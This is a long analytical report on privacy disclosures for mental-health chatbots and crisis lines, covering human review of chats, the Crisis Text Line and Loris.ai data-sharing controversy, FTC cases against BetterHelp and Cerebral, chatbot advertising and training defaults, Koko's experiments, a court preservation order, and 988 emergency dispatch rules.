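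A Meta spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company intentionally limits the personal information its contractors see and tells them how to handle what they come across. However, Meta permits contractors to access certain personal information when they work on projects to personalise its AI. This exception is important for a companion or general chatbot because the details used to personalise an answer often identify the user.

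Comparisons of privacy policies have found that human access to conversations is normal. Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* describes a study of six developers, some of which let people review transcripts for training. In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You*, Christakis (2026) looked at whether providers let people read conversations for any purpose, not only training, and found that every provider he examined reserves the right to do this. Only Gemini warned users in the interface, telling them not to enter confidential information or anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see.

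Google deserves credit for putting the warning where people type, but the warning is nearly useless as advice to people in crisis, because what they need to say is what they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. It would help them more to know how likely it is that someone will read their messages, who would read them and whether they can prevent it.

### Telling a user that someone read a particular chat

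Nora can learn from a general notice that people may read her conversations, but not whether anyone has. In the documents discussed here, OpenAI doesn't promise to message users after a review that ends without an alert or an enforcement decision, so users whom reviewers clear are the least likely to learn that someone read their conversations.

This weakens the right to appeal. A banned user knows about the ban and can object to it. If a reviewer wrongly concludes that Nora is dangerous but takes no action yet, she has no decision to appeal and doesn't know about the mistake. It may also stay on record, since Christakis notes that safety scores may persist for seven years. A message after the review would give her a chance to correct the mistake. Having to tell each person whose chat was opened would probably also make the company more careful about how many chats its staff open.

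The trusted-contact feature warns users individually when they are most distressed, so individual notice is technically possible. If people in crisis can cope with that warning, at least some could presumably cope with a calmer message a few days later.

Still, telling users that staff have read their chats carries risks. Somebody who has just survived a suicidal night may feel humiliated to learn that a stranger read about it, and may stop confiding in the chatbot or, worse, in anyone. A notification on a shared phone could reveal the crisis to a violent partner or to a parent the user has been avoiding. Because many flags are wrong, a provider would also have to notify many people who were never at risk, which would upset some of them without making them any safer.

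Evasion is a more serious problem when the user threatens someone else. A person who learns that a particular conversation drew attention can change the wording, open another account or move to a different chatbot. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that the alleged attacker in the Tumbler Ridge shooting opened a second ChatGPT account after OpenAI deactivated her first. That case shows that people can come back after a ban, which itself reveals the monitoring. It is weaker evidence about notices sent after a reviewer has found nothing wrong, because those users have no ban to get around.

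Reviewers also need protection. Their decisions can send police to someone's home or close an account somebody relies on, and an angry user might try to find them. This is a reason to withhold their names and locations, but it doesn't justify hiding that the review took place. A bank can likewise tell a customer that its fraud team checked a payment without naming the employee.

Most of these objections concern the timing and wording of a notice more than whether to send one. For self-harm, a provider could notify users after a short delay, inside their account rather than by a text message that shows on the phone's screen, and let them opt out in advance. It could wait longer if a clinician judged that the news would add to an immediate danger. For threats to others, it could withhold the notice during an investigation and send it once reviewers have dismissed the case. No provider appears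 to have published a trial of such notices, so their effect on distress and later disclosure is unknown. A small trial would be the sensible first step.

Quality review needs a different solution. To tell Nora that a contractor rated her chat, the company must keep a link between the chat and her account, which removing identifiers is meant to break. The company could record the selection in her account before removing the identifiers. Her settings could then show that the company chose one of her conversations for human rating in March, without the contractor learning who she is.

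### What an adequate disclosure contains

A user needs six facts to understand human review. OpenAI has published some information about most of them. The table shows that information alongside what someone in Nora's position would still want to know.

| Fact | What OpenAI has published | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers | Plans to harm others; signs of self-harm where there is a trusted contact or linked parent | Whether a suicide flag alone can lead to review |
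| Readers | "Trained personnel" and small specialist teams | Whether they are employees or contractors, and whether they have mental-health training |
| Access limits | Limited access, secure systems and confidentiality rules | Whether readers see the user's name, other chats and saved memories |
| Time to review | No general figure | Typical and longest waits, including at night and weekends |
| Outcomes | Dismissal, closer investigation, a ban, an alert or a police referral | What stays on record after a dismissal |
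| Appeal | Users can appeal enforcement decisions | A way to dispute a flag or a reviewer's judgement when there was no ban |

Quality review by contractors needs its own entry under each of these headings, because different things trigger it and different people read the conversations. Covering safety review and quality review in one sentence about "authorised personnel" hides the difference between a specialist deciding whether Nora is in danger and a contractor deciding whether the chatbot's reply was warm enough.

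The provider should state prominently how soon a person will review a flagged conversation, since a user may act on it. If it can't say when a person will see the message Nora writes at two in the morning, it should tell her plainly that nobody is watching the conversation live and that she needs to contact a crisis line or the emergency services herself.

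## Deciding whether crisis conversations may be shared: the Crisis Text Line case

If Nora texts a crisis line instead of a chatbot, a person answers her, but the line stores her messages and may let outsiders use them. Crisis Text Line, an American charity, gave Loris.ai, a company it had founded, access to de-identified conversations with people in crisis, which Loris used to develop customer-service software. The charity ended the arrangement in January 2022, days after the press examined it. Both sides agree on most of the facts, so the case is a good test of whether someone in distress can consent to such sharing by accepting terms of service.

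### What the charity collects

Crisis Text Line has offered free, 24-hour support by text message since August 2013. By January 2018, its trained volunteers had held more than 1.7 million conversations with 845,545 people (Pisani, Kanuri and colleagues, 2019, *Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships*). The charity had the messages, timestamps, area codes, and surveys in which volunteers recorded each texter's problems and any services the volunteers had recommended.

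A texter may return hours later and reach a different volunteer, so the charity has to store conversations. Over time, supervisors also began reading them to coach volunteers, and the charity used old conversations to improve its training and analysed people's opening messages to work out who needed an answer soonest. The technology researcher danah boyd, who was a founding board member, describes these decisions in *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* (2022).

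*Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai Controversy Highlights the Complexity of Informed Consent* (Eysenbach, 2025) quotes an example from a 2015 talk by Nancy Lublin, who co-founded the charity and led it at the time. She said that texts containing "numbs" and "sleeve" were a 99 percent match for cutting, and that the software could suggest a question for the volunteer to ask.

### How Loris.ai came about

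Volunteers told the board that their training also helped them at work and in their relationships. Lublin proposed selling similar training to companies. The charity needed steadier income, and boyd recalls that large technology companies were sending people in crisis to the line while contributing little or nothing to the cost. The board had rejected billing insurers and selling data outright, but it allowed Lublin to start a separate for-profit company. The charity kept a significant share of the new company and the right to a seat on its board.

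According to Reierson (2024), in *Commentary on "Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships"*, public records show that the company was created on 16 November 2017 and licensed to use the conversations on 10 January 2018. Reierson is a former volunteer who campaigned against the arrangement. The charity announced the company in a blog post in March 2018. The post, quoted by the fact-checking site Truth or Fiction, named the charity as majority shareholder and Lublin as chief executive of both organisations. Lublin therefore led both the charity that held the data and the company that sought to use it. Loris hired its own chief executive in August 2019, and Lublin stopped leading the charity in June 2020.

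The charity could have earned money from dividends or by selling its shares, and Loris had also pledged it part of its revenue. Loris also paid the charity rent for office space. But the charity's current chief executive, Trujillo (2025), writes in *Response From Crisis Text Line to "Commentary on 'Protecting User Privacy'"* that the data sharing itself brought no financial gain in the end.

The charity says Loris received de-identified conversation data, labels for the issues discussed and some training materials. It also says that Loris had to request the data, that the charity decided what to provide, and that Loris last accessed any of it in early 2020. Loris's advertising gave a different impression. The BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship* reported the company's August 2021 claim that its AI drew on an analysis of nearly 200 million messages.

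Trujillo's later totals average about 30 messages per conversation. At that rate, 200 million messages would be about 6.7 million conversations, roughly as many as the charity had held in its whole history by early 2022. Loris may have been advertising the size of the charity's archive rather than the amount of data Loris had received, but an exact count from either organisation would have settled the question.

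The purpose also changed. The board had approved access for building training that would improve mental health more broadly, but by 2021 Loris was selling software that assessed customers' moods from their messages and helped client companies' staff write replies. Better customer service may be worthwhile, but it is far from the benefit the board had in mind.

### What texters agreed to

Crisis Text Line maintained that all texters consented to its terms of service, which were linked in an automatic reply to anyone texting for the first time. The linked disclosure was about 50 paragraphs long, according to the Politico article that made the data-sharing arrangement widely known. At 60 words per paragraph, it would take about 12 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. Someone who has just texted that they want to die is unlikely to read for that long.

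Crisis Text Line board member danah boyd writes that "A ToS is not consent" and that she advised colleagues to assume nobody would read the terms of service (ToS). She wanted volunteers to know the code word that deleted a texter's data, so that they could explain it to anyone who asked. This was sensible, but it could help only texters who already suspected there was something to ask about.

From February 2016, the charity had also ruled out commercial use of its data, with the words "Never ever ever", on a page for researchers who wanted access. Reierson found that by 29 July 2017 it had replaced the page with one that contained no such promise. Few texters would have seen a page written for academics, so the promise probably did not influence many decisions to text. But the promise was public, and conversations from that period were in the charity's archive when it licensed the data to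 Loris.

### The reversal

Politico published its article on Friday 28 January 2022, and the charity at first defended itself. It had announced Loris almost four years earlier. It had also removed identifying details and kept control of what Loris could request. The charity argued that a business built on its expertise could help keep a free service running, which matters a great deal to people who can't afford other help.

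Some of the charity's supporting evidence was weaker, including a quotation from the privacy group EPIC calling it "a model steward of personal data". EPIC had written this in a 2018 letter supporting the charity's application for access to phone locations in emergencies. EPIC (2022) replied that it had based the praise on a conversation about academic research and had never carried out a technical review. The charity had not told EPIC about Loris, and EPIC called the use of its letter "out of context" and wrong.

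On 31 January Brendan Carr (2022), a member of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), wrote to the charity and Loris. The FCC helps to run the national suicide-prevention line, a separate service. Speaking for himself and not for the agency, Carr asked both organisations to stop the data sharing. He warned that people would be much less likely to seek help if they feared their conversations would not stay confidential.

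That evening the charity announced that it was ending data sharing, according to Popular Science's *One of the biggest suicide prevention hotlines amends its data-sharing practices*. Crisis Text Line said in *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service* that it had asked Loris to delete the data and had put a short summary at the top of its terms. It also promised to test better ways of getting consent. In March, Carr (2022) still urged the Federal Trade Commission to investigate whether the charity had engaged in unfair or deceptive practices.

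Trujillo later wrote that the charity had "required" Loris to return or delete the data, which is stronger than the request it announced in 2022. Neither statement says whether Loris confirmed the deletion or what happened to software it had already developed with the data, and deleting a transcript does not remove what a model has learned from it.

### A board member and the volunteers

Of those who approved the arrangement, boyd has given the fullest explanation. Some directors saw Loris mainly as a way to reduce the charity's financial risk, but she voted for it because she hoped that teaching more people to handle a crisis would reduce the need for a crisis line. She struggled with the decision at the time and writes that she would vote differently now.

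She chaired the board from June 2020 until early January 2021, after employees had raised serious concerns about the organisation. The board froze the agreement with Loris and planned to reconsider it in 2022, once a new chief executive was in place. During that time, she oversaw audits of the charity's privacy, data governance and possible bias. Her candid account shows that the board had doubts about the arrangement but let it stand for about 18 months because other problems seemed more pressing. Texters did not hear about these doubts until the press did.

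Volunteers had their own reason to object, since they wrote one side of each conversation. Reierson, who volunteered from April 2020 to August 2021, started a petition to end the arrangement. Other volunteers were shocked to learn that the for-profit project existed, according to *Crisis Data*, an ethics case study from Santa Clara University. Their surprise weakens the charity's defence that the relationship was public. Anyone who found the blog post could learn about Loris, but the charity had evidently not made sure that the people whose words it was sharing knew about the project.

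Trujillo replies that every volunteer had to accept policies disclosing that Crisis Text Line shared de-identified data with researchers. That is a fair answer about research, but it does not show that volunteers expected a customer-service company to use their conversations.

### The academic programme

The charity had already shown that it could share data more carefully. In 2016 and 2017 it ran a pilot programme for university researchers, which cost about $900,000. A committee of 15 people from 13 institutions helped write the rules. More than 100 teams applied, and the charity accepted 20.

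Each team needed approval from its university's institutional review board, a committee that checks whether research treats its subjects ethically. The charity then prepared a separate dataset with only the information the project needed. Researchers analysed it on a remote computer the charity controlled, with copying and exporting disabled. Staff also checked each manuscript before submission for details that might identify a texter.

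| | Academic programme | Loris.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Research of value to texters and the crisis field | At first training, later customer-service software |
| Approval | Staff, the ethics committee and a university review board | The charity's board |
| Data | A custom dataset for up to one year | De-identified data and training materials, on request |
| Commercial use | Prohibited | The purpose of the company |
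| Notice to texters | A link to the terms | A link to the terms |

The safeguards took a lot of work. Pisani and colleagues report that the first approved teams waited about nine months for their data, and that the programme at times strained the charity's ability to run its main service. The charity replaced the programme with a few trusted partners and researchers who worked on site.

The timing was also disputed. Trujillo correctly stresses that Loris did not exist during the pilot, but Loris had held its licence for a year when the paper about the pilot appeared in January 2019. The paper said that the charity had considered a separate company for sharing research data and decided against it. It gave no indication that the charity had by then created a company to use the data commercially. When the Politico story broke, the charity cited this paper in its defence.

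In a *Correction* (2024), the journal stated that two of the paper's authors, both leaders at the charity, had known about the licence. One of them, the chief data scientist, also chaired the ethics committee. The academic members had not known. They had therefore designed rules for universities while the charity decided separately about a company, so their expertise did not protect texters in the case where they probably needed it most.

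### Could someone recognise a texter?

Critics of the arrangement objected to the risk of re-identification, the lack of valid consent, and commercial use itself. These objections are easy to confuse because they usually appear together.

A colleague might recognise Nora from the details in her messages, and a stranger could use them to narrow down who she is. Suppose the charity removes her name and number but leaves an area code for a town of 200,000 people. If one resident in 80 is 29 years old, one in 20 works nights and one in 10 shares a flat, only about 12 people fit all three descriptions. These proportions are invented, and the calculation assumes the three facts are unrelated.

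Better de-identification at least partly answers this objection. The academic programme replaced details such as a university's name with vaguer ones, and limited what each team could see. As boyd acknowledges, scrubbing could not rule out re-identification, so the charity also relied on contracts that prohibited it. The risk was real, but neither EPIC nor Reierson reports that anyone recognised a texter in the Loris data.

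De-identification protects a texter's identity, but it can also prevent her from withdrawing her conversation. Once the charity has separated the conversation from her phone number, it may no longer be able to find it when she wants it deleted.

### Was the consent valid?

Removing Nora's name does not show that she agreed. Consent normally requires that a person understands the proposal and can refuse it. Texters were unlikely to read the terms, and they had to accept them to reach a counsellor. Someone who believes they would otherwise be alone all night would find it hard to refuse. The charity also helps children, for whom research rules are usually stricter.

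Eysenbach, who edits the journal that published the 2019 paper, agrees that a link to terms is not necessarily informed consent. But he points out that consent is not always possible in an emergency, and that review boards often waive it for de-identified data. In *Authors' Reply*, Pisani, Gallo and colleagues (2025) accept that the terms could have been simpler but defend the programme by pointing to review boards.

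This defence is reasonable for the academic projects, although it offers less assurance than it may seem to. According to the same reply, review boards often decide that a study of existing, de-identified data is not human-subjects research. In that case, the board may never examine whether the texters consented. Loris, a company selling software, did not need approval from such a board.

Nobody in a crisis should have to read a form before a volunteer answers, so the charity can reasonably store and sort messages without detailed consent. But licensing the messages to a software company is not urgent. The charity could ask about it days later, separately from the offer of help, and treat silence as a refusal. It already asks some texters for permission to follow up after a conversation. Fewer people would agree to share their data this way, and those who did might differ from those who did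 not. That would make the data less useful for research, but it would matter much less to a company that wants to improve customer service.

boyd makes the best case for using some data without explicit consent. If volunteers could not learn from past conversations, she argues, they would help the next person less well. I­t is hard to disagree with her about training volunteers. But the argument works because another person in crisis benefits, and it becomes weaker as the use moves further away from that person.

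### Is commercial use wrong in itself?

EPIC rejected the arrangement on more basic grounds. It said the charity had sought commercial value in people's most vulnerable moments, and that neither scrubbing the data nor including a statement in the terms could make this acceptable. This objection would apply even if re-identification were impossible.

An absolute ban is harder to defend. If a texter has recovered, understands exactly what Loris does, and wants the charity to earn money from her old messages, it is not obvious why anyone should stop her. Eysenbach also notes that hospitals and research centres commonly look for ways to earn money from their data. EPIC's objection is most convincing when nobody has asked the texter, as in this case.

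There are also practical reasons to treat commercial use differently. Income from data gives a charity a reason to collect more of it and keep it longer. According to research that Eysenbach cites, people trust researchers more than companies with their health data, so commercial sharing may deter some people from texting. This was Carr's concern, and perfect de-identification would not remove it, because people can be deterred even if no one is ever identified.

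The service clearly survived the controversy, as the charity's total rose from about 6.7 million conversations in early 2022 to nearly 10 million three years later. But that total doesn't include people who decided not to text, and their number is unknown.

Academic research can also have commercial uses. Reierson points out that one paper from the academic programme suggested customer service as a possible application of its findings. A ban on commercial projects controls who gets the data, but any company can use the published results.

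### What the policy allows now

Crisis Text Line's *Privacy Policy* of 17 April 2026 opens with a short summary in plain language, which is clearly better than 50 paragraphs with no guide. According to the summary, the charity may share texters' identifying details to prevent death or serious injury, and may share "anonymized" data with researchers, partners or the public. The full text allows the charity to share anonymized data with third parties "for any reason".

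The current policy lacks the firm promise that appeared on the researchers' page in 2016, and it does not rule out another arrangement like the one with Loris. Trujillo writes that the charity has never made money from personally identifiable information, but this assurance leaves room for a similar arrangement because the charity classed the data it gave Loris as non-identifiable. There is no sign that the charity plans one.

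Texters can ask the charity to erase their identifying information and transcripts by texting DELETE and confirming the request. The charity can refuse for several reasons, for instance if a request is impractical, and it cannot recall de-identified data it has already shared. It keeps identifying information for up to seven years and de-identified data indefinitely. Changes to the policy apply as soon as the charity posts them, and each new conversation counts as agreement, so returning texters would have to reread the policy to know the current terms.

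Volunteers have separate terms with equally broad wording. Under Crisis Text Line's *Volunteer Terms of Service & Privacy Policy*, they must email the legal department to request deletion.

### Questions for a board

Pisani and colleagues recommend that an organisation first ask whether it has the expertise, money and secure systems to share data, and whether it can de-identify the data effectively. These questions are sensible, but the charity could have answered yes to all of them and still approved sharing data with Loris. A board should also be able to answer the following questions before it shares any data.

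- What exactly will the recipient make with the data, and does the contract end if the product changes? Loris moved from training people to selling software for customer-service staff.
- Who in crisis will benefit, and could the organisation get the same benefit without sharing conversations? Loris might have managed with the training materials alone.
- Can the organisation ask people later, when they are calmer, and help them just as well if they refuse? What will it do about children?
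- Has an independent specialist tried to identify people in a sample of the data, including with the kind of knowledge that a relative or colleague would have?
- Does anyone involved in the decision also work for the recipient or stand to profit from it? That person should not take part, and the ethics committee should see commercial proposals as well as academic ones.
- What did the organisation promise when it collected the older conversations, and will it leave them out if the new use breaks that promise?
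- How will it verify deletion when the agreement ends, and what will happen to any software that the recipient has trained?
- Would the board be willing to put the arrangement in the first automatic reply? For Loris, the sentence might have read: "We share conversations, with names removed, with a company that makes customer-service software." If directors worry that this would stop people from texting, they have good reason to think that those people would not have agreed.

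## Disclosing use for advertising, training, research and court cases

Crisis Text Line's board voted on the licence for Loris.ai, but conversations can also be put to new uses much less formally, through advertising code on a sign-up page or a training setting that is on by default. Researchers may experiment on the people who write in, and a judge may order a company to keep chats that its users have deleted.

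### Health data sent to advertisers

BetterHelp, an online counselling company, asks new clients about depression, suicidal thoughts and medication before it matches them with a counsellor. In March 2023 the FTC charged that the company had repeatedly promised during sign-up that it would use or disclose this information only for limited purposes, such as counselling. The agency said BetterHelp then gave email addresses, IP addresses and questionnaire information to Facebook, Snapchat, Pinterest and the advertising company Criteo.

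BetterHelp used clients' email addresses, and the fact that they had been in therapy before, to have Facebook find similar people and show them BetterHelp's ads. The FTC says this brought in tens of thousands of paying users. BetterHelp could profit this way without sharing anything said in counselling sessions. It also did not limit how recipients used the data for their own purposes.

Fortune (2023) reported that BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million in partial refunds and said the settlement was not an admission of wrongdoing. At BetterHelp's prices of $60 to $90 a week, 50,000 clients would pay that much in about two weeks, so the other terms probably matter more. The order, which the FTC later made final, bans BetterHelp from sharing health data for advertising. BetterHelp must also get express consent before certain other disclosures and tell the recipients to delete the data they received.

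Cerebral, which provides mental-health treatment online, advertised "safe, secure, and discreet" services. In its 2024 case, the FTC charged that the company had also said in many instances that it would not share users' data for marketing without their consent. But tracking tools on its website and apps sent information about nearly 3.2 million people to companies such as LinkedIn, Snapchat and TikTok. According to the complaint, as quoted by MediaPost, the data went to 20 or more recipients and included treatment plans and appointment dates. Other companies usually write the code for these trackers, so a provider may not know everything it is sending unless somebody checks.

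Cerebral agreed to an order, subject to a court's approval, that bans it from using health information for most advertising and requires it to post a notice about the case on its website. It also agreed to pay more than $7 million. About $5.1 million of that was to refund customers who had trouble cancelling their subscriptions, not to compensate anyone for the loss of privacy.

Cerebral's privacy policies mentioned data sharing, but the FTC accused the company of hiding those passages in dense text and treated this as part of the deception. It did not accuse BetterHelp of hiding a disclosure in this way. Both companies settled, so no judge ruled on the argument. Still, a provider would be unwise to rely on an accurate paragraph deep in its policy when the sign-up screen gives the opposite impression.

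### Ads in ChatGPT and on Meta's platforms

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, and adults on the Free and Go plans may see them. Six months later, it had tens of thousands of advertisers, according to its newsletter. The arrangement differs from BetterHelp's because the conversations stay with OpenAI, whose software matches ads to what the user is discussing. Advertisers get totals, such as views and clicks.

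OpenAI promised in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that ads would not appear near health, mental health or politics. In April it relaxed the rule, so ads are no longer barred by default from conversations seeking medical, legal or financial advice. Search Engine Journal contrasted this change with the launch announcement. OpenAI's *Ad policies*, updated on 20 November 2026, still bar ads from conversations involving a suicide or self-harm crisis, significant mental-health distress in a specific person, or unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. But a passing reference to a sensitive subject does not necessarily rule out an ad. A user who mentions while working on a job application that she has been low since the spring might see one.

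That rule is defensible, since software needs a cutoff. But OpenAI gives users a simpler version in its help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, where it answers "No" to the question of whether ads will appear in sensitive chats. The page should mention the policy's exception and that the software can misclassify a conversation.

A more important gap concerns ads in later conversations. OpenAI's rules on sensitive subjects determine where an ad may appear, but with personalisation and memory on, the company may also use past chats to choose the ad. Neither document excludes past chats about suicide. Nora could see no ad when she writes her message at two in the morning, then ask about bedding on Thursday and see an ad chosen partly because of that message. OpenAI may well filter out such chats, but if it does, it should say so.

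Nora can turn off personalisation, or only the use of past chats and memory. Either way, she would still see ads based on the current chat. She can avoid ads without paying by accepting fewer messages and losing some features, or by using temporary chats, which don't show ads.

Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use conversations with its AI features to personalise ads and recommended content, including posts and reels. It said it would not use conversations about health, religion, sexual orientation and several other subjects to show people ads. This restricts what may influence an ad, wherever the ad appears, a protection that OpenAI's documents lack. But the restriction mentions only ads, not recommended content. If Nora told Meta AI that she wanted to die, Meta could fill her feed with reels about loneliness without breaking its promise as worded.

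Meta planned to start notifying people in its apps and by email ten weeks before it began using conversations with its AI chatbot to personalize ads. That is better than quietly editing a policy, but users could do little with the information. *Meta won't allow opt-out for AI chatbot's use to personalize ads* (Hersey and Figueiredo, 2025) reports that the company confirmed users could not opt out, and that the initial rollout excluded the UK, the EU and South Korea. Elsewhere, the only alternative was to stop using Meta AI (Fortune, 2025). The change went ahead on schedule, according to *Meta AI Chats & Ads Update*, an article by the marketing agency NuTech Digital, revised in June 2026.

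Both companies could close these gaps with one promise, if they can keep it: "We don't use conversations about suicide or self-harm to choose ads or recommended posts, now or later."

### Training on chats by default

Few users can see whether their conversations are used to train the next model. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) looked for this information in the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They collected 28 documents by starting with each company's main policy as of May 2025, following its links, and opening an account to see what appeared during sign-up and in the settings. They coded the documents by hand, using categories drawn mainly from California's consumer privacy law, and a second team member checked each person's coding.

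All six companies appeared to train on consumers' chats by default, but they typically excluded business customers' chats unless the customer opted in. The evidence on Amazon is thin because its written policies didn't address the subject, so the researchers relied on a notice in the chatbot. Only Microsoft described removing names, phone numbers and sensitive personal data from chats before training. OpenAI labels its training setting "Improve the model for everyone", which King and colleagues regard as an attempt to make people feel guilty about refusing.

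The researchers found that Amazon, Meta and OpenAI kept at least some chats indefinitely. Google kept chats for 18 months by default, except those a human had reviewed. A training notice should also tell users that opting out can't undo earlier training.

King and colleagues also conclude that four of the six companies appear to train on children's chats. Google said it used the chats of teenagers who opted in. For Amazon, Meta and OpenAI, the researchers inferred the practice because the companies accepted users from the age of 13 and announced no special treatment for minors. The paper contradicts itself about Amazon, because one of its tables lists the company as not allowing teenage accounts. Anthropic did not accept users under 18, and Microsoft said it excluded them from training.

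The study describes only what companies wrote, which may differ from what they did. Its most convincing finding is that the information was hard to find. The team needed six documents for OpenAI alone.

Anthropic changed its policy shortly before the study came out, and the researchers took this into account. The company had previously trained only on chats from consumers who agreed to it. From September 2025, it trained on consumers' chats unless they opted out, and kept those chats for five years instead of 30 days. Anthropic says its staff review chats only from users who allow training, but those users may now include people who never changed the default setting.

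Privacy policies are likely to keep changing. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) tracks the policies of 11 providers in five countries, using 74 past versions and 115 supplementary documents. New products and regulators' actions prompted most of the edits. Someone who read the policy carefully at sign-up may have missed a later change that matters to them, so a provider should tell users within the product about any new use of their chats and ask for consent again.

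The argument danah boyd made for training volunteers on past conversations also applies to chatbots. The provider could leave flagged chats out by default and, some days later, ask the user whether it may use that one conversation. Nora could then agree to help other people in crisis without sharing everything else she has typed.

### What Koko's users knew

Claude's banner may offer a safety-planning tool from Koko, a nonprofit that drew criticism in early 2023 for two experiments. In the first, users of Koko's peer-support network could let a bot built on OpenAI's GPT-3 draft their replies to one another, then edit, send or reject the drafts. The bot contributed to about 30,000 messages in a few days, according to Gizmodo.

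Rob Morris, Koko's co-founder, announced on Twitter that Koko's test of AI-assisted messages had provided support to about 4,000 people. Vice's *Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling* (2023) quotes him as saying that recipients rated these messages higher than purely human ones, but that "once people learned the messages were co-created by a machine, it didn't work". Many readers concluded that Koko had deceived its users. According to Gizmodo, Morris replied that by "people" he meant himself and his team. He said that Koko explained the bot when users joined and labelled each message "written in collaboration with Koko Bot".

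If Morris is right, recipients knew that a machine had helped. But people can't tell from a label on a message that they are part of an experiment, and they see it too late to ask for a reply written only by a human. Koko had not asked an ethics board to review the test, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database, and Morris argued that it was exempt from the usual consent requirements.

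The second experiment involved people at greater risk. Koko's software looked for crisis-related language on partner platforms such as Tumblr and directed people who used such language to Koko. There they saw a privacy policy and terms of service, which mentioned that Koko could use their data for research. A chatbot asked what they were struggling with. Those whose answers suggested danger went into a "crisis flow", where Koko randomly assigned them to a group, according to a press report reproduced on downes.ca. The researchers were testing a short online exercise and wanted to show that pointing young people to hotlines isn't enough, according to Malwarebytes' *"Just awful" experiment points suicidal teens at chatbot* (2023).

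Randomized experiments on what help to show suicidal people could produce evidence that saves lives. But "we may use your data for research" suggests that someone will study records afterwards, and it doesn't disclose that chance will decide what help a suicidal person sees. Asking for consent a few days later would work for training or for sharing old conversations, but by then an experiment has already affected the person's care.

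A provider could ask: "We're comparing two kinds of help, and a computer picks one at random. Do you want to take part? If not, you'll get our usual help now." Some people would close the window, and an ethics board might accept that as a reason to waive consent. If it does, the provider should tell participants about the experiment afterwards.

### The order to keep deleted chats

In May 2025 the court hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had deleted themselves. *Position* (2025), a paper on the privacy risks of language models, reports that the order covered consumer chats and data from API customers, who build ChatGPT's models into their own products. OpenAI's obligation to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, but the company still had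 to hold those it had already preserved.

Suppose Nora had deleted her conversation on 20 May. Under OpenAI's usual schedule, it would have been gone by 19 June at the latest. Instead, OpenAI would still have had it 99 days after that, when the obligation ended, and could not have deleted it even then, although Nora had no part in the lawsuit and her message had nothing to do with newspaper articles.

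An order to preserve a chat doesn't by itself give the other side's lawyers a copy, and a notice should make that distinction clear. Still, the order shows that a company can promise to delete data only as far as the courts allow. OpenAI's help page now mentions legal reasons for keeping a chat longer, but a reader would probably think this means an investigation of a particular user, whereas the order affected consumers in general.

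A provider can't predict such an order, but it can tell users as soon as one arrives. The best place for the notice is beside the delete button, where it could say, "A court has ordered us to keep deleted chats from today. We'll remove this one from your account but can't erase it yet." The provider should also explain who can open the preserved chats, and announce when the order ends and what will happen to those chats. Deleting chats on a short schedule gives users some protection, because a court can't preserve chats that were erased before its order.

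### Rewriting "we may share data with partners"

This sentence could describe BetterHelp's dealings with Facebook, a university study or the company that runs the servers. Nora can't sensibly agree or object to it. Suppose the provider of her chatbot actually wants to send conversations to a university, here a fictional one. It could write:

> If you agree, we'll send the text of your chats to researchers at Northfield University, who study how people ask for help. We remove names and phone numbers first, but someone who knows you might still recognise you. The researchers aren't allowed to use your chats for advertising. Sharing is off unless you turn it on under Settings > Research. You can turn it off at any time, but we can't take back chats we've already sent.

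The new version specifies the recipient, the data, the purpose and how to opt out. It also describes the limits of removing names and of opting out. The drafter has to check that all of this is true. If an analytics company also receives the chats, the provider needs to add a sentence disclosing this and offer a separate choice, because a user may be willing to share chats with a university but not with the analytics company.

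Based on the FTC's account, an equally specific notice from BetterHelp would have read: "We use your email address and the fact that you've been in therapy to help Facebook find people like you and show them our ads."

A large provider may share data with dozens of recipients, too many to list on one screen. It can group the companies that only store or transmit data under a link, but the screen where users make their choice should name anyone who reads crisis conversations or uses them for their own purposes.

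## Warning people that help may be sent without their consent

The helpline banner in Nora's chatbot leads to a service with different rules. Anthropic tells Claude's users that it does not pass their conversations to the helplines. But if Nora contacts a helpline and the counsellor believes she is about to kill herself, the counsellor may ask the emergency services to come to her flat, even if she objects. Crisis lines were doing this long before chatbots existed, so the best evidence on how non-consensual rescue works, and what people know about it beforehand, comes from them.

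### How a crisis line decides to send help

The 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline is a national service in the United States that people can call, text or message online. More than 200 independent centres answer, and the nonprofit Vibrant Emotional Health administers the network with federal funding. All centres must follow the *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy*, which the Lifeline last revised in June 2024 and was due to review in May 2026.

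Counsellors have to ask everyone whether they have recently thought of suicide and whether they have done anything that day to harm themselves. 988 Lifeline's *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024): Supplemental Guide* recommends asking within about five minutes, or within the first five to seven messages of a text conversation. If Nora says she has recently thought of suicide, the counsellor assesses her desire to die, her intent, her capability to act, and any "buffers", such as people or plans that hold her back.

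The counsellor then decides whether she is at imminent risk, meaning she is likely to seriously harm or kill herself in the very near future unless somebody acts. She can meet this definition if she says she wants and intends to die and is capable of killing herself. 988 does not define "very near" in hours. In *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?*, published by Vibrant, Drapeau (2024) acknowledges that the definition depends on the counsellor's judgement and that two counsellors may assess the same situation differently.

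Even if Nora is at imminent risk, the counsellor must first try to agree with her on something less drastic. They might write a safety plan together, listing her warning signs, ways of coping, people she can contact and steps to make her surroundings safer. She might also agree to wake her flatmate, go to a hospital, or see a mobile crisis team, whose mental-health workers would come to her.

If Nora remains unwilling or unable to act for her own safety, or if a suicide attempt is already in progress, the counsellor must request emergency services with or without her consent. Under the policy, this is a last resort. A supervisor must be available at all hours, and 988 prefers that the supervisor approve each request in advance but doesn't require it. The "involuntary" category includes people who are medically unable to consent as well as those who refuse.

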